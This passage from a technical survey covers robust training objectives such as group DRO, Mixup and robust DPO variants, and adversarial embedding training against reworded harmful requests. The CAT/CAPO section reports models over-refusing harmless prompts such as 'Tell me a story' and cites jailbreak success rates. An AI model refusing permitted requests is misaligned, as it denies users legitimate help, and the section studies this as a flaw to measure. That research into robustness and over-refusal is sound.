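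These improvements are hard to credit to the theory. For ten classes and ρ = 1, the derivation requires ν to be at least 3, but the experiments used ν = 1 and squared the change in the scores. Pang and colleagues had already found that squared error trains better than KL divergence, so using squared error in the stability term may explain much of the gain.

### Why distributional robustness can select the ordinary classifier

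A new objective can be a sound measure of robustness and still produce the same model as the old one. Hanselle and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Hu, Niu and colleagues that DRO with a divergence-based ambiguity set reduces to ordinary training in classification if the set has no further structure.

The reason is easy to see with the 0-1 loss. Every example is either an error or not, and the adversary gains most by raising the weights of all the errors equally. The worst-case error then depends on the classifier only through its ordinary error rate p. For a chi-squared set of radius r, the formula from the section on distributions gives

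worst-case error = p + √(r · p(1 − p))

until this reaches 100%. With r = 1, an ordinary error of 5% becomes 26.8%, 10% becomes 40%, and 20% becomes 60%. The numbers look much more pessimistic, but the order of the classifiers is the same, so the best one is too. A larger radius makes the figures worse without changing the winner, unless it is so large that every classifier reaches 100%.

With cross-entropy, DRO over a KL set does change the predicted probabilities. It minimises a positively tilted loss, which flattens them in the same way as alpha-loss with α below 1. The most likely class stays the same, so a flexible model with unlimited data makes the same decisions. A model too simple to match the true probabilities must trade off fit between examples, so the new example weights can move its decision boundary.

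Adding structure to the ambiguity set can also make DRO select a different model from ordinary training. Suppose 90% of scans come from an old machine and 10% from a new one. Classifier A is wrong on 2% of the old scans and 30% of the new ones, and classifier B on 5% and 10%. Their overall error rates are 4.8% and 5.5%, so ordinary training and unstructured DRO both select A. Group DRO compares each classifier's error rate on its worst group, 30% for A and 10% for B, and selects B.

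### Reweighting a network that fits every example

Group DRO can have no effect if the network fits all its training data. Its adversary changes the weights of the groups, and these weights affect the solution only when the model can't fit every example. For example, a model might be trained with squared error on two examples, with targets 0 and 1. If it must predict the same value for both, it predicts 0.5 when they have equal weight and 0.9 when the second has nine times the weight of the first. If it can tell the inputs apart, it predicts 0 and 1 with any positive weights.

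Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so the argument takes one more step. Put a negative example at x = −1 and a positive one at x = 1, with ten times the weight on the positive. Let the score be k(x − c), where c is the threshold and k the steepness, and let the loss be e^(−margin), which behaves like cross-entropy at large margins. For a fixed k, the best threshold satisfies

10e^(−k(1 − c)) = e^(−k(1 + c))

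so c = −ln 10/(2k).

| Steepness k | 2 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best threshold c | −0.58 | −0.12 | −0.01 |

A larger k always allows a lower loss on these two examples, so training keeps increasing k, and the threshold drifts back to the midpoint that equal weights would give. Penalizing large weights or ending training early stops k from growing and preserves part of the shift.

Byrd and Lipton found in 2019 that example weights affected deep networks early in training, but the effect faded once the networks could separate the training data. An l2 penalty restored some of the effect, while dropout did not. Zhai and colleagues later extended the theory to methods that change the example weights during training, including DRO, for linear models and sufficiently wide networks. They also showed that a penalty does not help if it is too weak to disturb the fit to the training data.

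The best-known demonstration is a 2020 experiment by Sagawa, Koh and colleagues. The Waterbirds dataset consists of pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds that usually match the bird. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which blond men are rare, the task was to recognise blond hair. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

| Data | Weight penalty | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
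|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong | 21.3% | **84.6%** |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong | 37.8% | **86.7%** |

With the standard penalty, both methods fitted nearly all the training images in every group. This removed group DRO's entire advantage over ordinary training on CelebA, but only part of it on Waterbirds, where group DRO still gained 17 points. The strong penalty kept the networks from fitting everything, so fitting some groups well meant fitting others worse. Ordinary training then did poorly on the rare group. Group DRO did well on it, though its average accuracy fell by about one point. Using the strong penalty without group DRO lowered accuracy on the rare group in both data sets, and on CelebA neither change would have looked promising if tested alone.

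In Hanselle and colleagues' own Waterbirds runs with a weak penalty, group DRO improved worst-group accuracy only slightly, from 76.6% with ordinary training to 79.7%. They also point out that a batch can contain no images from the smallest group. That group has only 56 of the 4,795 training images, so it is missing from about a fifth of all batches of 128. In those batches, a worst-group loss computed from the batch alone targets the wrong group.

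### Noise, Mixup and label smoothing in least squares

Other methods change the training data instead of the weights. Hanselle and colleagues work out exactly what three of them do for a linear model with squared error and an intercept. Here r = y − w·x − b is the residual of an example, and R is the average of r² over the data.

*Gaussian input noise* replaces x with x + e, where each coordinate of e has mean 0 and variance σ². The residual becomes r − w·e, and its square is r² − 2r(w·e) + (w·e)². On average the middle term is zero and the last is σ²‖w‖². Training on noisy inputs is therefore the same as adding a *ridge penalty*, a multiple of the squared length of the weights.

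*Mixup* trains on blends of two random examples i and j, with a share λ of the first and 1 − λ of the second in both the input and the label. Because the model is linear, the residual of the blend is λrᵢ + (1 − λ)rⱼ. Its square equals

λrᵢ² + (1 − λ)rⱼ² − λ(1 − λ)(rᵢ − rⱼ)²

The first two terms average R. The average of (rᵢ − rⱼ)² is twice the variance of the residuals, or 2(R − r̄²), where r̄ is the mean residual. With c for the average of λ(1 − λ), the Mixup objective is

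(1 − 2c)R + 2c · r̄²

An ordinary least-squares fit with an intercept already has a mean residual of zero, so it minimises both terms of the Mixup loss, and Mixup leaves the model unchanged.

*Label smoothing* shrinks labels of −1 and +1 to −a and +a, where a is slightly below 1. Since (ay − w·x − b)² = a²(y − (w/a)·x − b/a)², the weights and intercept that minimize squared error are a times those for the original labels.

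An example with two uncorrelated features shows how the methods combine. The features have variances 1 and 4, and ordinary least squares gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.2. Adding noise with variance σ² to each feature multiplies its weight by v/(v + σ²), where v is the feature's variance. The Mixup shares are uniform between 0 and 1, so c = 1/6.

| Method | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
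| Ordinary, or Mixup alone | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| Label smoothing, a = 0.9 | 0.360 | 0.180 |
| Noise, σ² = 1 | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| Mixup, then noise with σ² = 1 | 0.160 | 0.145 |
| Noise, σ² = 1.5 | 0.160 | 0.145 |
| Label smoothing and noise, σ² = 1 | 0.180 | 0.144 |

Using mixup before adding noise is redundant, because a different amount of noise alone gives the same model. Mixup multiplies R by 1 − 2c = 2/3 and leaves the ridge penalty unchanged, which makes the penalty 1.5 times as strong relative to R. Tuning both mixup and noise therefore adjusts only the penalty's relative strength. Mixup also adds nothing to label smoothing.

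Noise shrinks the weight on the low-variance feature more than the other, while label smoothing shrinks both equally, so neither alone can reproduce the last row, which combines them. But adding smoothing to noise changes only the size of the scores. It multiplies all weights and the intercept by 0.9, which never changes the sign of a score, so the combination classifies every input exactly as noise alone does.

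### Where the equivalences break

These results require both the squared loss and a model that is linear in its input, and Hanselle and colleagues give a counterexample for each condition. The first uses a logistic model trained with cross-entropy on inputs of −1 and 1. A quarter of the labels are positive at −1, and three quarters are positive at 1. Ordinary training matches both shares with a slope of ln 3, about 1.10. Mixup blends the two kinds of example, which creates inputs in between whose average labels lie on a straight line. At an input of 0.5, the line gives 0.625, but the logistic curve gives 0.634. The curve is too steep for the blended data, so training with Mixup gives a smaller slope.

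The second keeps squared error but uses the model b + wx² on the points (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Ordinary training fits all three exactly. An equal blend of the outer points has input 0 and label 1, but the middle point has label 0 at the same input, so Mixup moves the model away from the perfect fit. Deep networks are nonlinear and usually train with cross-entropy, so neither condition holds for them. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether two methods duplicate each other.

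### What a change of loss needs in order to matter

A new loss can change the outcome only if it changes the ranking of some models that training can reach. A designer can often check this easily. If the old and new objectives both rise with the same quantity, such as the overall error rate, tuning the radius of the ambiguity set won't help, and the set needs groups or some other structure. If every group's training loss is already close to zero, reweighting the groups has little effect unless a penalty or early stopping prevents the model from fitting the training data completely.

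A new objective can change a model's parameters and scores without changing its decisions. This is useful if the predicted probabilities matter, but not if the goal is to change the decisions. A surrogate loss can also approach its minimum while the target error does not, so tracking the training loss can't replace measuring the target error.

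## Robust objectives for training language models on preferences

Developers train chatbots partly on comparisons, in which an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Some of these labels are wrong, and the annotators may not resemble the eventual users or agree with each other. Researchers have written robust objectives for each of these problems, mostly by modifying the same loss.

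That loss starts from the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that every answer has a hidden reward r. People prefer answer a to answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so they prefer an answer whose reward is 2.2 higher 90% of the time. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward model to the comparisons. It then trains the language model to maximize reward minus β times its KL divergence from a *reference model* π_ref, which is usually the same model before this stage of training. For the model π that maximizes this objective, r equals β ln(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

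This extra term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues used this fact to train on comparisons without a separate reward model, a method they called *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the margin is

m = β · [ln(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))]

and the loss is −ln σ(m), the logistic loss. Let p = σ(m) be the probability that the model implicitly gives to the labelled ranking. If β = 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of y⁺ and halved that of y⁻, then m = 0.14 and p = 0.53.

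A gradient step increases a pair's margin with a strength of 1 − p, called the pair's *pull*. A pair with p = 0.9 has a pull of 0.1, while a pair with p = 0.1, which the model ranks in the opposite order to its label, has a pull of 0.9. The robust variants differ mainly in how much they change the pull of such misranked pairs.

### Flipped labels

Estimates of how many preference labels are wrong vary widely. *PORT* (2026) cites studies that found errors in 20% to 40% of the labels in common datasets, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that real noise rates are mostly between 5% and 20%.

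Suppose that annotation errors reverse each label with probability ε, below one half. Reversing a label changes the loss from ℓ = ln(1 + e^(−m)) to ln(1 + e^m), which is exactly ℓ + m. Two corrections use this reversed loss in opposite ways:

- *Label-smoothed DPO*, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, averages the two losses: (1 − ε)ℓ + ε(ℓ + m) = ℓ + εm.
- *Noise-corrected DPO*, from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtracts the reversed loss: [(1 − ε)ℓ − ε(ℓ + m)]/(1 − 2ε) = ℓ − εm/(1 − 2ε).

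Smoothing therefore lowers every pull by ε, and the noise correction raises every pull by ε/(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.1, a misranked pair with p = 0.1 has a pull of 0.8 under smoothing and 1.025 under the noise correction. Although the noise correction is designed to handle wrong labels, it increases the pull of pairs with wrong labels as well as that of the more numerous pairs with correct labels.

Averaged over the label noise, the corrected loss equals ℓ, the loss under the true label. If ℓ + m is the loss under the flipped label, the corrected loss is [(1 − ε)ℓ − ε(ℓ + m)]/(1 − 2ε) when the observed label is correct, with probability 1 − ε, and [(1 − ε)(ℓ + m) − εℓ]/(1 − 2ε) when it is flipped, with probability ε. The terms in m cancel in the average. Noise-corrected DPO therefore has the same population minimiser as DPO on clean labels.

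Suppose 90% of people prefer answer a, and errors reverse 10% of the labels. Then 82% of the labels mark a as the preferred answer. Given unlimited data, ordinary DPO learns 82%, smoothing learns 75.6% and the noise correction recovers 90%. All three rank a first, but the difference matters because a language model generates text from its probabilities. The corresponding margins are 1.52, 1.13 and 2.20, so smoothing moves the model only about half as far from the reference as clean labels would.

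The noise-corrected loss has no lower limit, because its term −εm/(1 − 2ε) keeps falling as the margin m grows. On finite data where each prompt appears only once, a large model can therefore keep lowering the loss by memorising every label, including the wrong ones. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their theory by limiting the size of the parameters. In the simplest case, they find that the correction needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels, or 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.1 and 25 times at ε = 0.4.

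In a test of noise-corrected DPO, researchers trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, 40% of them reversed at random. A separate sentiment model scored the reviews on a scale with a maximum of about 1. Noise-corrected DPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean data, while ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and label smoothing 0.83. The test favoured noise-corrected DPO because the noise was exactly the kind it assumes and the researchers knew the noise rate.

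The true error rate in Anthropic's HH dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness is unknown, so ε = 0.1 was chosen by trying several values. With Llama-2-7B, the noise correction raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred answers by 51.2% over the starting model, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for smoothing.

### The sign of the tilt in Dr. DPO

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, take a different approach that does not require an estimate of the error rate. Their loss, Dr. DPO, is

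−β′ · ln(average of e^(−ℓ/β′))

Dr. DPO ("Distributionally Robustifying DPO") discounts high losses, although the paper describes it as optimising against worst-case scenarios. Its formula is a tilted loss with a negative tilt, t = −1/β′. The derivation maximises the average log-likelihood over distributions near the data, so it selects the nearby distribution that the model already fits best. This is distributionally favourable optimisation, whereas DRO selects the one it fits worst.

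In the paper's example, two pairs have log-likelihoods of −0.1 and −1.0, and the second has a flipped label. With β′ = 0.1, Dr. DPO gives them weights of about 2 and 0. The worst case for the model would put all the weight on the second pair, although Wu and colleagues call Dr. DPO's weighting a "worst-case distribution". Their theoretical guarantee has a similar problem, because it puts an upper bound on the log-likelihood, but a guarantee of good performance would need an upper bound on the loss.

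*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) introduces KLDPO, which takes the worst case over a KL ambiguity set. KLDPO weights each pair in proportion to e^(ℓ/τ), a positive tilt with t = 1/τ. The next table compares the pulls on four pairs. The model ranks the last pair in the opposite order to its label. The weights for Dr. DPO and KLDPO average 1.

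| Objective | p = 0.9 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.1 | Last pair's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 56% |
| Label-smoothed, ε = 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 67% |
| Noise-corrected, ε = 0.1 | 0.225 | 0.325 | 0.525 | 1.025 | 49% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 16% |
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 2.57 | 90% |

Label smoothing lowers the gradient weight of the last, misranked pair but raises its share of the total, because it subtracts the same amount from every pair's weight. Only Dr. DPO gives the misranked pair little influence on training, which helps if the label is an error but hurts if it records a real minority preference.

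With its default setting, β′ = 1, Dr. DPO has the same minimiser as the loss 1 − p, but it avoids the slow start that loss had on 100 image classes. DPO training usually starts from the reference model, where m = 0 and p = 0.5 for every pair, so Dr. DPO starts with the same pull as ordinary DPO.

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on the HH data with some labels reversed at random. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the labels. The win rate is how often GPT-4 chose the model's answer over the one labelled as preferred in the dataset.

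| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Label-smoothed | 63.5% | 55.3% | 51.5% | 45.7% |
| Noise-corrected | 64.4% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | **66.2%** | **58.8%** | **56.7%** | **61.7%** |

Dr. DPO leads in every column, which supports giving misranked pairs less weight when labels are wrong. But its win rate was five points higher with 40% of the labels reversed than with none. Wrong labels should not improve the answers, so small differences in win rate mean little here.

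Later methods also reduce the influence of pairs whose labels may be wrong. *PORT* lists one method that removes pairs when a reward model scores the two answers too similarly, and another that limits the influence of outliers. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) gives less weight to pairs whose margins are fragile. It reports higher accuracy than dedicated noise-robust methods on Pythia-2.8B, both when labels are flipped at random and when the flips depend on the lengths of the answers. The second test matters because a single error rate ε cannot describe annotators who systematically favour short answers.

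### When users' preferences differ from the annotators'

Xu and colleagues designed KLDPO for labels that are correct but come from the wrong population. They also proposed *WDPO*, which uses a Wasserstein set and approximates the worst case by adding the gradient penalty described earlier to the DPO loss. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cautions that the distance used to define such a set may not match what people consider similar.

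In their most direct test, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded expressions of fear, then shifted the evaluation towards anger. DPO did best when the evaluation matched training but got worse as the evaluation moved away from it, while both robust methods stayed stable.

They also trained Llama models on preferences from an automatic reward model and tested them on general benchmarks. The table gives scores from 0 to 1.

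| Model | Test | DPO | WDPO | KLDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Following instructions | 0.55 | 0.62 | **0.74** |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Mathematics | 0.08 | 0.06 | **0.19** |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Following instructions | 0.62 | – | **0.75** |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 0.03 | – | **0.22** |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Multistep reasoning | **0.44** | – | 0.36 |

These benchmarks measure ability, so they are weak evidence about robustness to a change in whose preferences count. With DPO, the 8B model scored lower in mathematics than the 3B model, which suggests that DPO training damaged the 8B model and that KLDPO partly avoided the damage.

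The settings were also extreme, with τ = 0.005 for the 3B model and τ = 0.01 for the 8B model. At τ = 0.005, a pair whose loss is 0.02 higher than another's gets 55 times the weight. If the code follows the published formula, most of each update comes from a few pairs in the batch, and a single wrong label could dominate the update.

In Xu and colleagues' theory, the bound on the parameter error also shrinks more slowly for the two robust methods than for DPO. It shrinks as n^(−1/4) rather than n^(−1/2), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could close this gap.

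More recent work tries to specify which part of the data may shift. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) targets changes in the prompts and uses a total variation set. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues for modeling uncertainty only in the preference labels, because developers can control which prompts and answers they collect but can't remove the uncertainty in human preferences by collecting more data.

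*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) combines three kinds of shift, each with its own radius: in the mix of groups, in the prompts within a group, and in the preferences for given answers. For the third kind, an adversary may reverse each label with probability up to ρ. Reversing a label raises the loss only when the model ranks the pair as labeled, so the loss becomes ℓ + ρ · max(m, 0). With ρ = 0.1, the pulls in the four-pair example are 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. These match label smoothing except on the misranked pair, which keeps its full pull. Jian and Yang give noisy feedback as one reason for this term, but the term does not reduce the pull of a label that is probably wrong.

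### The worst-off group of annotators

If the data record who gave each label, a designer can apply group DRO to DPO. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) minimises the largest average DPO loss of any group. Each training step multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows with that group's loss, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and updates the model with the weighted loss. If the first two of the four pairs above came from one group and the last two from another, the second group would eventually get all the weight, and the pulls would be 0, 0, 0.8 and 1.8.

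The method also adds the group's identity to the prompt, and this changes what the objective can achieve. Suppose 80% of the comparisons come from a group that always prefers answer a, and the rest from a group that always prefers b. A model that doesn't know who is asking has to compromise:

| Objective | Probability that a is better | Majority's loss | Minority's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 80% | 0.223 | 1.609 |
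| Group robust DPO | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |

When two groups disagree about which answer is better, the robust solution treats them equally by favoring neither answer. If the prompt names the group, the model can learn both groups' preferences. Group weights then matter mainly when one group's preferences are harder to learn, or when training stops before the model fits both groups.

Ramesh and colleagues tested this with Gemma-2B, a small open model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 examples per country. They used a variant of DPO called *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, (m/β − 1/(2β))². This gives the margin a finite target, so training does not keep increasing it. Over five runs, the group-robust version had a lower worst-group loss, a higher worst-group accuracy and a smaller gap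 between the best and worst groups than ordinary IPO.

The second and fifth groups had the worst results. If the numbering follows the order above, these are Egypt and Japan, which had 570 and 712 examples, so giving more weight to the smallest groups would have missed them. In simulations where the groups differed only in size, weighting by size did nearly as well as the robust method.

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no significant advantage when groups are balanced and equally difficult, and that focusing on the worst group can reduce average performance. As a compromise, they propose minimising (1 − χ) times the average group loss plus χ times the worst group loss, where χ runs from 0 to 1.

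### Worst-case changes to embeddings

The objectives so far protect against bad or unrepresentative comparisons. A developer may also want a model to keep refusing harmful requests when someone rewords them to get around its training. A language model converts each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) defines the perturbation set as a small l2 ball around each embedding and trains the model on embeddings changed within that ball.

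Let x be a harmful request, y a refusal, ŷ a harmful answer, and δ the permitted change that makes ŷ most likely. With an explicit weight λ on the last term, the objective of their first method, CAT, is

−ln π(y | x + δ) + ln π(ŷ | x + δ) − λ · ln π(y_u | x_u)

The first term rewards refusing, the second penalises the harmful answer, and the third rewards good answers y_u to ordinary requests x_u. Because the second term has no lower limit, Xhonneux and colleagues reduce its effect once it passes a cutoff.

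With λ = 0, a model that refuses everything minimises the first two terms. The third term helps more when the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If the model can't distinguish a harmful request from an equally common harmless one, it refuses both with the same probability r. Leaving out the second term, the loss is −ln r − λ ln(1 − r), which is lowest at r = 1/(1 + λ). The model then refuses 91% of both kinds at λ = 0.1, 50% at λ = 1 and 20% at λ = 4. Raising λ therefore reduces over-refusal, but it also makes the model refuse fewer of the harmful requests it confuses with harmless ones. Better training examples can reduce this conflict by teaching the model to tell the two kinds apart.

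The ordinary requests in the third term also need to resemble the harmful ones in style. An earlier method, R2D2, included such a term, but its model refused "Tell me a story" and accepted "Could you please tell me a story?" The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, and the model apparently learned to refuse that style. On 40 harmless requests phrased as commands, the CAT models refused far less often than R2D2's model.

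The second method, *CAPO*, trains without ordinary requests. It applies the IPO loss to the refusal and the harmful answer, and gives the trained model altered embeddings and the reference model unaltered ones. The loss has a finite target, 1/(2β), which limits how strongly training favours the refusal and helps keep the model close to the reference. A smaller β raises the target. In experiments with Gemma, a smaller β or a larger perturbation radius made the model more robust and less useful.

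Most points in an embedding ball do not correspond to any text, and a reworded request usually lies outside the ball, so robustness within it does not guarantee robustness to real prompts, though it carried over well in tests. One automated text attack succeeded on 10% of harmful requests against a 7-billion-parameter model trained with CAT, compared with 40% for R2D2, and CAT needed less than 1/299 of R2D2's computation. Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO resisted every attack in the main comparison, but with only 40 test requests, its true failure rate could still be several per cent. Training Gemma with CAPO but without altered embeddings did not make it more robust.

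Over-refusal is easy to miss in such comparisons because many standard benchmarks test a model without the chat format, while safety tests use it. A model can therefore refuse most requests in a chat and still score well on the benchmarks. To check for this, Xhonneux and colleagues put their harmless requests in the chat format and counted the refusals by hand.

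## Choosing an objective and setting its parameter

The accuracy reported for a robust training method depends on tuning as well as on the objective, and equal tuning often shrinks the differences between methods. *CTBENCH* reports that, on handwritten digits at a radius of 0.3, the best newer method led plain interval training by 0.52 points of certified accuracy in the published results but by only 0.15 after both were retuned. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) cites a similar finding by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz from 2021, that ordinary training matched most algorithms designed for unfamiliar kinds of data when every method was tuned in the same way.

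Settings unrelated to robustness can greatly affect a model's error. In *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) tested 19,208 configurations of networks trained in a standard phase and an adversarial phase. Tuning the two phases separately cut the error by up to 80% on clean inputs and up to 43% on attacked ones.

Training two methods under identical conditions can still favour one of them. Hanselle and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a quarter of the labels wrong. Mixup beat ordinary training by 1.8 points after 60 passes through the data and by 7.2 points after 180. When they used validation data to choose the length of each run, Mixup led by 1.9 points, so most of the 7.2-point lead came from training the baseline for too long.

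### Three choices and four stages

To compare objectives fairly, Hanselle and colleagues express them all in one formula:

min over f of Φ over Q in U(P_ref) of E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)]

P_ref is the *reference distribution*, U is the ambiguity set around it, and Φ is the rule for resolving the ambiguity, such as taking the worst or the best case.

| Method | Reference distribution | Ambiguity set | Rule |
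|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Training data | Reference only | None needed |
| Input noise | Data with added noise | Reference only | None needed |
| Mixup | Blends of two examples | Reference only | None needed |
| Label smoothing | Data with softened labels | Reference only | None needed |
| Label relaxation | Training data | Labels with up to α of their probability moved | Best case |
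| Wasserstein DRO | Training data | Wasserstein ball | Worst case |
| Group DRO | Training data, by group | New group weights | Worst case |

Label relaxation gives zero loss to any prediction close enough to the label. With α = 0.1, for example, the loss is zero whenever the model gives the labelled class at least 90% probability.

The training procedure turns these choices into four stages, which it applies to each batch of examples:

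1. Add noise to the inputs or blend them with Mixup.
2. Move each input within a small radius to increase its loss.
3. Soften or relax the labels, or move some of their probability to the class the model considers least likely.
4. Combine the losses with a positive or negative tilt, over single examples or groups.

The network then takes one gradient step. Each of the four stages has its own adjustable strength and can be switched off, and switching off all four gives ordinary training. An automatic search can therefore choose the methods and their strengths together.

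In the experiments, stage 2 is a three-step PGD attack within an l2 ball, with the same radius for every image. The results for "Wasserstein DRO" are therefore results for adversarial training, which is the ∞-Wasserstein case.

### Corrupted photographs

Hanselle and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on 19 kinds of corruption, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects. They tried the same number of settings for each of the 32 combinations of five methods, and used three ways to choose the final setting. The table gives the error on corrupted images.

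| Method | Chosen on clean images | Chosen on the other three groups | Chosen on the tested group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 25.1% | 25.1% | 25.1% |
| Input noise | 25.0% | 22.4% | 20.9% |
| Mixup | 23.0% | 22.1% | 21.8% |
| Wasserstein DRO | 19.5% | 16.7% | 14.2% |
| KL tilt | 26.0% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Label smoothing | 25.8% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Selected single method | 24.4% | 16.7% | 14.0% |
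| Selected combination | 24.0% | 14.8% | 12.2% |

The last column is an oracle reference, because designers rarely have labelled examples of the exact shift their model will face. The first column shows that clean images were enough to find a useful radius for Wasserstein DRO, but not to identify it as the best method. Using clean images only to set the radius for Wasserstein DRO gave an error of 19.5%, while using clean images to choose among the single methods gave 24.4%.

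Most of the benefit of validating on other corruptions instead of clean data was in the noise group, where the error of the selected combination fell from 44.7% to 21.5%. For weather, it fell from 14.2% to 11.9%. In one of the three runs, validating on other corruptions gave slightly worse results for weather and digital effects than validating on clean data.

Adding more methods did not always reduce the error. With settings chosen by clean validation loss, Mixup, Wasserstein DRO and label smoothing together had an error of 15.7%, while all five methods together had 16.3%. Wasserstein DRO also raised the error by 6.2 points on low-contrast images and 2.6 points on foggy ones, which the average error does not show.

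The poor result for the KL tilt is little evidence of how strong tilts would perform. Hanselle and colleagues set the tilt through the *effective sample size*, which is one divided by the sum of the squared example weights. For the four losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0, a tilt of 1 gives an effective sample size of 2.0 out of 4. In the CIFAR-10 search, the effective sample size ranged from about 115 to 125 out of 128, so the tilt barely changed the weights.

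### From helpfulness to harmlessness

In the second experiment, Hanselle and colleagues trained a small reward model on helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic's HH conversations. They tested it on harmlessness comparisons, where guessing gives an error of 50%.

| Method | Error, chosen on helpfulness data |
|---|---|
| Input noise | 38.8% |
| Wasserstein DRO | 40.1% |
| Mixup | 46.1% |
| Label smoothing | 48.0% |
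| Label relaxation | 48.3% |
| Ordinary training | 49.0% |
| KL tilt | 49.2% |

Ordinary training was barely better than guessing, and input noise lowered the error by about ten percentage points. But when helpfulness data was also used to choose the method, the error was 48.0% for a single method and 47.4% for a combination. Choosing with half of the harmlessness data, another oracle reference, gave errors of 38.6% and 32.1%, respectively, on the other half.

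Input noise succeeded partly because of the search range. No method at any strength improved the validation loss on helpfulness data by more than 0.0001, so Hanselle and colleagues allowed any strength that had a measurable effect and raised this loss by at most 5%. Even the weakest noise in the range was about a third as large as the typical distance between two inputs. The range therefore imposed robustness that tuning on validation loss would not have produced. The reward model also used fixed embeddings from a network already trained on HH data, so the test covers only the part trained on top of them.

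### Why ordinary validation favours too little robustness

With unlimited data, a model trained with a robust objective can at best match the model that minimises ordinary risk on validation data from the same distribution, and it does worse whenever robustness reduces accuracy. In the medical test example, the error on unaltered scores rises with ε, so validation on those scores selects ε = 0, even if the instrument in use can shift scores by 1.

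With limited data, a small amount of robustness can improve ordinary accuracy by reducing overfitting, so validation may select a weak setting instead of none. This happened on CIFAR-10, where Hanselle and colleagues used ordinary validation data to set each method's range of strengths, and every range fell at the weak end of the values they had tried. Stronger settings might have done better on corrupted images, but the main comparison did not include them.

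Validation can also fail to separate good settings from bad ones. *HyperTime* (2023) found that models with nearly the same low validation loss could have very different losses on data from later periods. It proposes validating on several past periods and considering both the average and the worst loss.

A designer with data from several sources, such as hospitals, can also leave out one source at a time and choose the strength that works best on the omitted sources. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses this method to choose the size of an ambiguity set. The method helps only if the differences between known sources resemble future differences.

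When the designer knows how the mix of inputs will change, reweighting the validation data can be enough. In the earlier scanner example, classifier A (wrong on 2% of old scans and 30% of new ones) beat classifier B (5% and 10%) overall because only a tenth of the scans were new. If half of future scans will be new, each new scan should count 5 times and each old one 0.56 times. The estimated error rates become 16% for A and 7.5% for B.

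All these methods use information about the shift. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real distribution shifts, points out that they do so even when the training is ordinary. A fair comparison therefore has to give every objective the same validation data.

### Parameters with a direct meaning

A designer can avoid some of this tuning if the parameter corresponds to something known.

| Parameter | What it controls | Direct meaning |
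|---|---|---|
| ε | Largest change to an input | Yes, if the norm fits the disturbance and the label stays the same |
| ρ, over perturbations | Share of perturbations on which the model may fail | Yes in the definition, less so in training |
| ρ, over examples | Smallest group that CVaR protects | Yes |
| q | Emphasis on high losses, or trust in implausible labels | No |
| t | How quickly an example's weight changes with its loss | Indirect, through the effective sample size |
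| α | Shape of a loss, or the mix of two bounds | No |

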